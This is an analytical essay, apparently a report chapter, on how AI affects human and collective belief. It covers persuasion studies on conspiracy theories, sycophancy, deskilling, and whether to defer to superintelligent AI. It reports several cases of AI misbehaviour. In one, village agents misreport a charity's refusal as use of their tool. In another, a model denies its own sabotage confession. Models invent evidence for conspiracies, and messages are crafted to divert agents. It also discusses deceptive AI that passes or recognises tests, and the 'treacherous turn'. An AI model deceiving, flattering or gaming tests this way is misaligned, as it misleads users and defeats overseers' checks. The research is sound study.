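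Deliberately designed ideas may be easier to stop. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues used trial and error to develop messages that would persuade agents to adopt a cause and pass it on. One message led a team of coding agents to set aside their work and start a project to protect whales. Harmful causes spread less well than harmless ones, newer models mostly resisted better, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

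### How this differs from human rumour

People spread false stories too, but agents can do it much faster. Kozobarich reports that in the Village, a suggestion for a scavenger hunt grew in five minutes into a plan for time capsules, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones, as each agent praised the last one's additions. A person who joined the conversation an hour later would have found a finished plan.

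False beliefs spread more uniformly among copies of one model than among people. A human crowd usually includes someone who is stubborn or badly informed, or who has heard a different story. A thousand copies have much the same weaknesses, so a claim that convinces one will probably convince most of them. Agents can also pass on a claim word for word through a shared file, whereas people change a story as they retell it. But agents change stories too when they summarise them. After the charity Heifer International politely declined a tool that the Village's agents had built, the agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and later told people that Heifer was using it to check more than 100 million people.

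Agents also have nothing of their own to lose by being wrong. A human organiser who believed in 93 imaginary guests might check the list to avoid an empty park and an embarrassing conversation. But having something to lose can also make rumours harder to correct, since people who admit a mistake may lose friends or standing. Agents have no such reason to hold on to an error, which may be why a short warning often works so well on them.

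The greatest advantage is that computers can keep a complete record. Nobody can interview everyone who passed on a rumour, but AI Digest could trace the contact list back to o3. Researchers can also rerun a conversation with one line changed, as Vaid did with the labels on cheats. And because people design the networks, they can decide which agents listen to which. Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, studied networks of 100 models and found that more of them learned the truth when the most influential ones had the correct documents.

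A record helps only if the reader trusts it more than they trust the group. In one Village game, some agents had the secret job of sabotaging a project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the public chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but several others began to doubt it, and the agent that first noticed the confession apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

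## What relying on machines does to human judgement

People still vote, spend money and run governments, so their beliefs continue to shape events even as machines do more of the reasoning. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could make those beliefs worse. AI can persuade and manipulate people. It can encourage cognitive offloading, the use of outside tools to reduce mental effort, and so weaken people's own thinking. And people and AI systems can learn from each other in loops that narrow the range of ideas in circulation.

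Yang and colleagues write that the loops already make ideas more alike. They claim less certainty about the other effects, saying that the loops "may potentially lead to fragmentation" and describing cognitive decline as a risk. They also think AI could greatly improve what people believe, though not by default. The best evidence that AI could do this comes from experiments on conspiracy theories.

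### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that people keep believing conspiracy theories because the counter-evidence they have seen is not good enough. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little, because believers hold a theory to meet an emotional need or to show loyalty to a group. In the experiment, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's reasons in a short conversation, while a control group talked to it about something else.

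Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent, and the drop was still there two months later. People also believed less in theories they had not discussed. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

In June 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues' corrected data, published that September, cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and give the same 20 per cent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the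 result in two experiments of their own.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time. In the first experiment, 1,290 participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
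| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly mattered. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so some of the other features may have small effects. In a second experiment with 903 people, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated subject. A single tailored message had about 79 per cent of the effect, so most of the benefit does not depend on conversation. The effect was larger among people who trusted AI more, but belief still fell by more than ten points among those with low trust.

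Most participants did not abandon their theory. In the second experiment, 23 per cent of the believers who had the standard conversation ended up thinking their theory more likely false than true, compared with under 2 per cent of those who chatted about something else.

### Where correction is weaker

The AI can draw on decades of evidence about the moon landings, but on much less in the week after a shooting. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 people) and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). In both, belief in conspiracy theories fell about seven points more among people who talked with the AI than in a control group, and more than among people who read a list of the known facts. After the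 Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on reminding people how little anyone knew.

The evidence on whether this lasted is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found hiding on his property. People the AI had argued with after the first attempt had about half the odds, compared with the others, of saying that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second. But a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversations had made no difference to beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan.

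Beliefs about health may be harder for AI to change. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues had people debate a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Belief fell by 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 when they thought it was a person, although the chatbot had the same instructions in both cases. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), which covered conspiracy theories in general, had found no such difference in how far belief fell. In neither experiment did the effect come from people deferring to a machine because it was a machine.

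In all these experiments, researchers recruited the participants and told the AI to disagree with them. Outside a laboratory, people choose which chatbot to use and what to ask it, and a believer may never ask it to argue against their belief.

### Talking people into them

If evidence changes minds, invented evidence might change them too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The table shows how far average belief moved on the same 100-point scale, and how many of the model's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

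| Model | Rise when it argued for | Fall when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The true side of the argument had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than the arguments against it, and their trust in AI rose more after a conversation that had misled them. A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to mislead people. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

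Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead people by about two-thirds and left its ability to correct them almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model stated true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it was still 64 per cent as effective as before, because it could select suggestive facts and leave out their context. A fact-checker who checked each claim in such a conversation would find few errors.

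Some results are reassuring. In the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, 16 per cent of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. People also seem more careful about what they say in public. The share who would post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by at most 9 points after they heard the case for it. These were practice posts that nobody published.

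The researchers also told everyone who had been misled what had happened and had the AI correct its false claims. That left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. It was the right thing to do, but it means nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction, which people misled by a chatbot at home don't get.

### Political persuasion and accuracy

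*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest test of persuasion, in which almost 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The methods worked mainly by getting the model to give more information, and where they made it more persuasive they also tended to make it less accurate.

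The conspiracy experiments suggest that this trade-off between persuasion and truth is limited to some cases. GPT-4o argued against false theories just as well when it had to be accurate, presumably because plenty of true evidence was available. Among the recent models that agreed to mislead, Claude told the fewest falsehoods and raised belief the most. Falsehood may help mainly when a model needs more supporting facts than the truth provides. On a political question with respectable arguments on both sides, a campaign that rewards its chatbot only for changing minds would have no reason to limit it to true claims.

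### Hearing one's own view from a machine

None of these experiments tested a chatbot that simply flattered people. Flattery comes partly from how developers train models, and it tends to reach the people who most need correcting. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models wrongly agreed far more often with people who seemed closed to disagreement. According to *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), one way people hand judgement to a machine is by keeping a belief because an AI keeps affirming it.

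Even someone who reasons well could become too confident by talking to a chatbot that always agrees with him. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that his colleagues are plotting against him, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. He assumes that a chatbot will agree with him 70 per cent of the time if he is right and 30 per cent of the time if he is wrong, so he should multiply his odds by 70/30 each time it agrees. After five conversations in which it agrees, his odds are about 104 to 1, and he is 99 per cent sure. He has calculated correctly, but from a false assumption. The chatbot would have agreed with him whatever the facts, so its replies were not evidence of a plot.

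*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) develops a fuller model of this kind, in which two obvious remedies reduce the danger of spiraling without removing it. A chatbot that never says anything false can still choose which truths to mention, much as GPT-4o did when it had to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. Some users remain at risk even when warned that the chatbot may flatter them, because they cannot tell which replies are flattery. The model shows that such spirals are possible but does not estimate how many people fall into them.

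An AI trained on people's judgements can amplify a slight bias they share and make other people more biased in turn. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. People chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53 per cent of the time, and an AI trained on their answers chose it about 65 per cent of the time. New participants who worked with that AI became more inclined to answer "sad", and the effect was larger than when people worked with other people. The experiments had 1,401 participants in all and measured quick judgements rather than convictions.

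### Skills that weaken with disuse

Writing has spared people some memorising, and calculators have spared them some arithmetic. In *Position: AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou point out that such tools have often led people to reorganise and specialise their thinking, without any general decline. They argue that AI is different because it can also weigh the evidence and recommend a conclusion. They think the danger is handing over this work without deciding which parts people should keep.

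Much of the evidence that people are losing skills is weak. *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts* describes a 2025 study by Gerlich in which people who used AI tools often did worse on a test of critical thinking, especially those aged 17 to 25. But people who find critical thinking hard may be more likely to use AI.

Randomised trials avoid this problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of trials in which people who had used AI help gave up sooner and did worse once they had to work alone. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher during practice than students without one, but 17 per cent lower on a later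 exam, when nobody had a chatbot. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did even better during practice, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared.

Experienced professionals may lose skills too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. This was not a randomised trial, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. If the decline is real, it happened within three months, among the people responsible for noticing what the AI misses.

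Checking is hard even for people who have kept their skills. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) summarises research showing that people accept AI suggestions even when they are wrong, and that a deliberate obstacle, such as a prompt to stop and reflect, makes them more critical again. This fits the Turkish result, since in both cases the outcome depended on whether the tool left people some of the thinking to do. But people tend to prefer tools without obstacles, so companies competing for users have little reason to add them.

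### When scientists take prediction for understanding

Scientists who rely on AI can lose understanding without losing any skill. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) warned that they may produce more while understanding less, and may not notice. Suppose a model accurately predicts which pneumonia patients will die, and doctors conclude that it has found the signs of severe disease. It may instead have learned that the sickest patients have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine. If so, the predictions would be good only until the hospital changed its equipment, and the doctors' explanation would have been wrong all along. The Riemann proof is less likely to mislead people in this way, because everyone knows that nobody understands it yet.

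Messeri and Crockett also feared "monocultures of knowing" (quoted in *Technohybridism*, 2026), in which some methods and points of view crowd out others. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) now provide some evidence for this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, an analysis of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics that science as a whole studied shrank by 4.6 per cent as AI spread. This may be because AI works best where data are already plentiful. The shrinkage is small, and a count of topics cannot show whether anyone understands them less well. The worry about an illusion of understanding is well argued, but there is still little direct measurement of it.

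### Whether fluent answers replace judgement

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which a plausible answer takes the place of weighing the evidence, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. They say that this harm to judgement "persists even when systems are factually accurate".

Research has found that people judge a statement more likely to be true when it is easy to read, and that jurors find confident witnesses more credible. Language models write fluently and usually sound confident whether they are right or wrong.

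In the conspiracy experiments, the AI had only about a third of its usual effect when it argued fluently without evidence or reasoning. People were therefore weighing the content, not simply accepting fluent text. But they did not check the facts, and invented ones persuaded them about as much as real ones. They seem to judge whether an argument would be good if its facts were true, and trust the machine to get the facts right. This is a weakness, but people have the same one when they read a newspaper or listen to a doctor.

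Whether relying on accurate systems weakens people's judgement remains untested. The trials on disuse come closest, since they show that help can leave people worse at working alone. Researchers could test the question directly by giving people a highly accurate assistant for several months, planting a few errors in its answers, and comparing how many they caught with how many they would have caught at the start. If they caught just as many, relying on an accurate assistant would be no worse for their judgement than relying on an encyclopedia.

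### What happens to errors that people share

An AI can make each of its users more accurate but make them less accurate as a group. In the earlier example, 100 judges made independent errors with a typical size of 10, but their average was typically off by only 1. If they all adopt the answer of one AI whose typical error is 4, each judge's typical error falls from 10 to 4, but the typical error of their average rises from 1 to 4, because they now all make the same mistake.

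The result reverses if people started with a large shared error. If all 100 had also shared a bias of 8, their average would have been off by about 8, and adopting the AI's answer would have cut that in half. So a common assistant helps most with beliefs that people were already wrong about together, as long as it has not learned the same mistake from them. A popular conspiracy theory is a good example because the evidence against it is plentiful and easy for a model to find. The reduction in shared error on such beliefs is well established, at least for people who agree to talk with the AI.

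AI's power to mislead people within a single conversation is just as well established, so shared false beliefs that once arose in many places can now start with a company's instructions to its model. GPT-5.2's refusals show that one decision by a developer can protect everyone who uses a model, but a bad decision would reach the same people just as fast.

Relying on machines is more likely to deepen the errors people share when it confirms their biases or lets their skills fade. Laboratory studies have found that a feedback loop can exaggerate a slight common bias, and that people can lose unaided skill after a short period of help. How far either effect goes over years of ordinary use is unknown. The two matter together because the people best able to catch a machine's mistake are those who did not learn the answer from it and still know how to work it out.

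## Whether to defer to a mind one cannot check

It matters less whether people can catch a machine's mistakes if the machine makes far fewer mistakes than they do. Nick Bostrom based his principle of epistemic deference on this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defines a superintelligence as a mind that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Principle of epistemic deference*, humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than people's.

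In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom expected a superintelligence to give better answers than people on policy and long-term planning, and on ethics so far as ethical questions have answers that reasoning can reach. People could then hand over many of their investigations and decisions to it. But he warned that its designers would have to give it the right goals first, because it might become too powerful for anyone to correct. His case for deference therefore depends on the AI's goals as well as its knowledge.

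### What greater accuracy justifies

Suppose a person and an AI both answer a yes-or-no question. The AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the person 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

- The AI is right and the person wrong on 0.95 × 0.20 = 19 per cent of questions.
- The AI is wrong and the person right on 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 per cent of questions.

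Suppose an AI answers 95 per cent of questions correctly. A person disagrees with it on 23 per cent of questions, and the AI is right in about 83 per cent of those disagreements. If the person always adopts the AI's answer, they will also be right 95 per cent of the time. If they keep their own answer in a random quarter of the disagreements, they will be right about 91 per cent of the time. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls this the "track-record" argument for letting a more reliable authority's verdict replace one's own reasons altogether.

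The person's opinion still adds some information, because the AI is right 99 per cent of the time when the two agree and 83 per cent of the time when they disagree. Someone who will act only when at least 90 per cent sure should act when the two agree and look for more evidence when they disagree, even though the AI's answer is the most likely to be right in both cases.

The AI may also share some of the person's errors, since it learned from people. Suppose it gets five questions in every 100 wrong, and the person makes the same mistake on four of them. The AI is then right in 16 of 17 disagreements, or 94 per cent, which makes deferring look even better. But the two now agree on a wrong answer four times in 100 instead of once. Deferring cannot correct those four errors, and no disagreement will draw attention to them.

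### When the AI may be misreporting

Now suppose there is some chance that the AI deliberately gives a wrong answer to this question. It might be pursuing a goal of its own, or its developer might want people to believe something false. If the chance is 10 per cent, the AI's answer is right 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of the time and wrong 14.5 per cent of the time. Multiplying by the person's 20 and 80 per cent, as before, gives the second row of this table:

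| Chance of a deliberate wrong answer | AI right, person wrong | AI wrong, person right | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 4% | 83% |
| 10% | 17.1% | 11.6% | 60% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 19.2% | 44% |

If there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI's answer is deceptive, a person who disagrees with it is more likely to be right than the AI is, although the AI knows far more. At about 16 per cent, the two are equally reliable. These figures assume that a deceptive answer is always false. An AI that deceived by reversing its own opinion would sometimes be right by accident. In a disagreement, it would have a 61 per cent chance of being right if the chance of deception were 10 per cent, and a 46 per cent chance if it were 20 per cent.

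People can't tell from an AI's past record how likely it is to mislead them, because an AI with something to gain would do so only where it mattered. If, for example, it lied only on the one question in 100 that concerned whether to give it more power, its overall accuracy would fall from 95 to 94 per cent, and probably nobody would notice.

### Whether anyone could judge such a mind

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom himself described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, so that people will release it, and reveals its real aims only when nobody can stop it. Critics had suggested testing an AI in a closed environment until it seemed safe, but Bostrom argued that a clever enough AI could pass the tests whatever its aims.

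The law lecturer John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compared this reply with one that some religious believers give about God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would presumably allow suffering only where some greater good required it. Yet some suffering seems pointless, such as that of a deer that burns unseen in a forest fire. Believers known as sceptical theists answer that God may have reasons no human mind could grasp, so people cannot tell whether such suffering really is pointless.

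Critics of sceptical theism object that, on this answer, a sceptical theist who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree cannot be confident that she should help, because for all she knows the child's suffering serves some greater good. Some critics add that she could not tell whether God was lying to her.

Danaher argues that people who treat an AI as inscrutable may face a similar problem. If good behaviour is no evidence of good aims, nothing the AI does can show that it deserves trust. He sees two possible conclusions and does not choose between them.

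Perhaps Bostrom's argument is absurd and he should give it up or revise it. Engineers routinely and successfully judge machines by their past performance. Danaher likens Bostrom's doubt to David Hume's point that past sunrises cannot prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is logically correct but sensibly ignored by everyone.

Perhaps Bostrom is right and people should be much more worried than he is. If so, they should stop AI research and hope that no existing system is hiding its abilities. Even the benefits of AI would not reassure them, because they could not tell whether something that helped them now would harm them in the long run.

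The principle of deference relies on people's own judgement that a superintelligence is knowledgeable and honest. The further its mind is beyond theirs, the more they would gain from an honest answer, but the less they can trust their judgement that the answer is honest.

How useful a test is depends on how likely a dishonest AI is to fail it. Suppose people initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI is dishonest. If a dishonest AI fails 5 per cent of tests and an honest one never fails, then 100 passes in a row reduce that chance to about 0.15 per cent. If a dishonest AI can recognise every test, the chance is still 20 per cent after a million passes.

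The charge of absurdity is convincing for the systems Danaher mentioned in 2015, Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. But the principle of deference covers only systems that reason and plan better than people, and those are the most likely to recognise a test. Danaher also sees one reason to take the doubt more seriously for AI than for God. Believers think God made everything, so the whole world is evidence of his intentions, but the only evidence of an AI's intentions may be its behaviour in an artificial test.

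### Finding out what a model knows

Even an AI with no hidden aims may not tell people what it knows, because training on human approval rewards the answers that judges prefer. If a company in 1950 had trained a model to examine slides of human cells, with biologists marking its answers, the model might have learned to answer that humans have 48 chromosomes, as biologists then believed, even if it had internally counted the correct 46. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting such information out of a model.

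A company might build an honest model, which gives the answer that its own workings support, or a pleasing model, which gives whatever answer the judges will accept. On every question where the judges know the truth, the two give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so a thousand such questions would not show which kind the company had built. The models differ only where the judges are wrong or cannot tell, and people would most want a superintelligence's advice on questions that no human judge can answer.

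*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers handing over to AIs virtually all the work of making later AIs safe, managing other risks and choosing a strategy. Redwood thinks that doing this in a rush would carry huge risks but may be the best option if there is no way to gain more time. The AIs would have to do their honest best on long, open-ended tasks that nobody can check and that differ greatly from anything people could check during training. The essay mostly assumes that developers have separately made sure the AIs are not secretly working against them.

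Redwood Research recommends deferring first to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires and no more capable than top human experts. Weaker AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to be plotting against people. People can also keep some tasks, such as strategic decisions, until later AIs are good enough at them. Redwood hopes the first AIs would make their successors more trustworthy, but says it is unclear how easy it would be to start this process. The advice is in tension with Bostrom's principle, under which the most capable AI has the best claim to deference.

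*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes a more direct test. Developers could hold back recent data, as in Shulman's idea for training forecasters, and check whether the model makes superhuman forecasts of events after 2020 and finds the main discoveries made since then. If the process reaches better conclusions than people would, the essay recommends deferring to it. A model that aims to please its judges would gain nothing on this test by repeating their mistakes, but the test gives weaker grounds for trusting the model on questions nobody will ever be able to settle.

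*Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes automating the research in stages. AIs would first do safety research whose results people can check, and those results would help people automate the more conceptual research, which is much harder to evaluate. The essay gives this plan "a real shot" but says it could plausibly fail. Timing could also be a problem. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that people may want AI's help with early decisions about advanced AI, and asked how capable AI would be by then and how people would know whether to trust it.

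### Trusting a doctor and trusting an AI

People already defer to minds they cannot check whenever they accept a doctor's diagnosis. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls patients' trust in doctors legitimate because doctors have the training and experience to make better recommendations than most patients. People do not usually treat a calculator as an authority the way they treat a doctor, but many now treat generative AI as one. The paper argues that seeing an AI as humanlike makes people more likely to defer to it, though seeming humanlike has nothing to do with whether its answers are right.

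A patient has several other reasons to trust a doctor. The doctor has passed examinations, can explain the diagnosis and may hesitate when unsure. A doctor who makes a serious mistake can lose a licence or face a lawsuit, and the patient can ask another doctor who trained elsewhere. But a surgeon who earns money from operations may recommend too many, and the calculation about misreporting applies to that surgeon too. Patients know about this motive, though, and can allow for it.

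In some ways an AI is easier to judge than a human expert. Testers can run a scan-reading system on 10,000 old scans with known outcomes, more than a doctor would have time to read for an examination. The system also does not get tired. Lange thinks few current systems deserve the status of an authority, but that narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical trials and doctors can question odd results.

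An AI is harder to judge than a doctor in other ways. Lange points out that it may give no reasons and show no hesitation, and that its good record may lead users to assume it has already considered everything they know. A blind spot in a widely used system also harms patients in every hospital that has it, not just one doctor's patients.

Lange therefore rejects the view that an AI's verdict should replace a user's own reasons. He would have users defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but hold back in four situations:

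1. The question lies outside the area in which testers have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
4. The user has a relevant reason that the system probably did not consider.

A doctor might know, for example, that a shadow on a scan is an old surgical scar, which the system had no way to learn. The rule keeps most of the benefit of deferring and allows for such cases. But each exception depends on somebody noticing a reason to make it. Lange hopes that looking for exceptions will keep doctors skilled, although doctors whose skills have already faded will notice fewer of them. A second AI's opinion is worth less if the two systems share blind spots. And a system that set out to mislead people would try to leave no sign that an exception was needed.

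In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research set three conditions for trusting AI systems that find and pass on knowledge. The systems should have competence that people can test, make claims that others could prove wrong, and have the habits of a good inquirer.

Competence includes telling established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping up as facts change. A system should make its claims open to disproof by giving an accurate account of its evidence and reasoning, and of the circumstances in which its conclusion would fail. A user who cannot judge the conclusion could still watch for those circumstances. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning shown by current models may be a plausible story for an answer the models had already reached. They also note research in which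 explanations made people trust a system too much.

Good habits include truthfulness, admitting ignorance and changing one's mind when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues would judge these by behaviour, whatever goes on inside the system, so this condition faces Danaher's problem. They also say present systems pursue accuracy mostly because training rewards it. Such a system could stop being accurate wherever accuracy was no longer rewarded.

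If AI comes to know more than people in some subject, testers will no longer be able to grade its answers. Marchal and colleagues propose that testers instead judge whether its reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. Testable claims help, but plausibility is a weaker guide, since many biologists in 1955 would have found the correct count of 46 human chromosomes implausible.

Human experts are also trustworthy partly because of institutions such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. Marchal and colleagues want equivalents for AI, including secure records of which system produced a claim and on whose authority, and collections of knowledge that people have checked and protected. These would help people trace a false claim and hold a developer responsible, but they would not reveal a mistake that the AI shared with the people who checked the collection.

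### Why people might still need to understand

People might have reasons not to leave all inquiry to an AI even if they could be sure it was more accurate than they are. Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, though not that it shares human values. They argue that people should still lead research, because one indispensable aim of science is lasting human understanding that serves human ends.

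Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons why human understanding matters. It is valuable in itself. It lets a community notice and correct failures, including those of the AI systems it relies on. And it lets a society decide together what to pursue, since people cannot challenge what they do not understand. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the second reason would carry less weight if people could confirm without AI's help that a system was reliable and shared their aims. The other two reasons would not change.

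Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test for giving a research task to AI. First, the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. Having an AI check that results can be reproduced passes easily if researchers already understand the work, but letting it decide what the results mean fails. Nobody can see whether a researcher formed an opinion before asking an AI, so Heidari and Mohseni would check understanding in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers, where people must answer for their work without help.

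AI may produce correct results faster than people can understand them. Heidari and Mohseni propose labeling such results "verified but not yet understood", a label that fits the Riemann proof. People could use these results, but authors would have to say when an argument relied on one. Funders would pay researchers to explain them, starting with those that many other findings depend on and those whose failure would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. The labels would also let a field measure how much it depends on AI.

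### How well the replies to five objections hold

Requiring people to understand research could delay a cure, and people could die as a result. Heidari and Mohseni answer that their test does not stop anyone from using a treatment that works in clinical trials, just as doctors use lithium without fully explaining its effects. In extreme cases, researchers could also skip the work of understanding while they search for a cure. The stakes would have to be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives would have to agree democratically, and the researchers would have to disclose the decision and prioritize explaining the results later.

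This reply works well for treatments that already exist, but less well for finding new ones, because money spent explaining a drug that works is not spent finding the next. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge this tradeoff and think it worthwhile, but they do not say at what point it would stop being so. The exception for emergencies is also hard to apply. A disease that kills 100,000 people a year kills 50,000 during a six-month delay, so researchers studying many ordinary diseases could call the stakes exceptional.

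Another objection is that scientists have always relied on experts whose work they cannot follow. The philosopher Ortmann argues that relying on an AI likewise requires only that it has proved reliable. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when scientists trust a human expert, somebody in the community understands the work and can answer questions about it. This difference matters to science as a whole, because a community will struggle to repair a method that none of its members understand. It matters less to a patient, who understands a pill no better when a doctor recommends it than when an AI does. It disappears once an AI has explained its result well enough for some people to defend it themselves.

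Science also loses understanding all the time. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni point out that the understanding usually passed to other people, such as the software's designers, and that earlier tools left people to judge the results. AI can take over the whole process, including the checking. In 1977 Appel and Haken published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. A computer had checked more cases than any person could, but mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program. Heidari and Mohseni's reply holds up well. It doesn't show that AI will leave people without understanding, but it gives a reason to watch whether anyone still understands the work AI has taken over.

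Some people would solve the problem by counting AI systems as members of the scientific community, so that whatever they understand adds to what the community understands. Heidari and Mohseni accept that future systems might earn membership, but they think understanding serves human ends only when people hold it. That claim is too strong, because an AI that understood a virus and designed a good vaccine would serve the people it saved even if none of them could explain how the vaccine worked. Their better argument is that people need a check on AI that does not come from AI, at least until they can confirm by other means that it is reliable and shares their aims.

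The last objection concerns an AI that knows human values perfectly and could choose research questions better than scientists and funders do. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an AI that could predict an election with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and choose. Similarly, people form their values partly by arguing about them. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI propose research priorities and make many routine choices, as long as people set the standards and could refuse.

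This is their most persuasive reply, and it conflicts with Bostrom's 2003 suggestion that people unsure how to value an outcome could ask a superintelligence how they would have judged it after thinking for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence. The estimate could save people from their own mistakes if such questions have correct answers, but if people partly create the answers by deliberating, it is only a forecast of a decision they have not made. The comparison with an election also has limits. Scientists and funders now choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, so many current choices lack the authority that deliberation would give them. The comparison also applies only to the choice of values, so a public deciding between two vaccine programmes would have no democratic reason to prefer a human estimate of how many lives each would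 save.

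## How early errors could become permanent

A public that chooses the worse of two vaccine programmes can usually look at the results and change its mind. Most collective errors end because new evidence keeps appearing and people who never shared the mistake eventually take over. Biologists miscounted human chromosomes for three decades, but they could still examine the cells, and they corrected the number in 1956. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can revise a belief or value any more, because whatever could have corrected it has gone or is controlled by those who hold it. A locked-in error could persist after everyone who made it has died.

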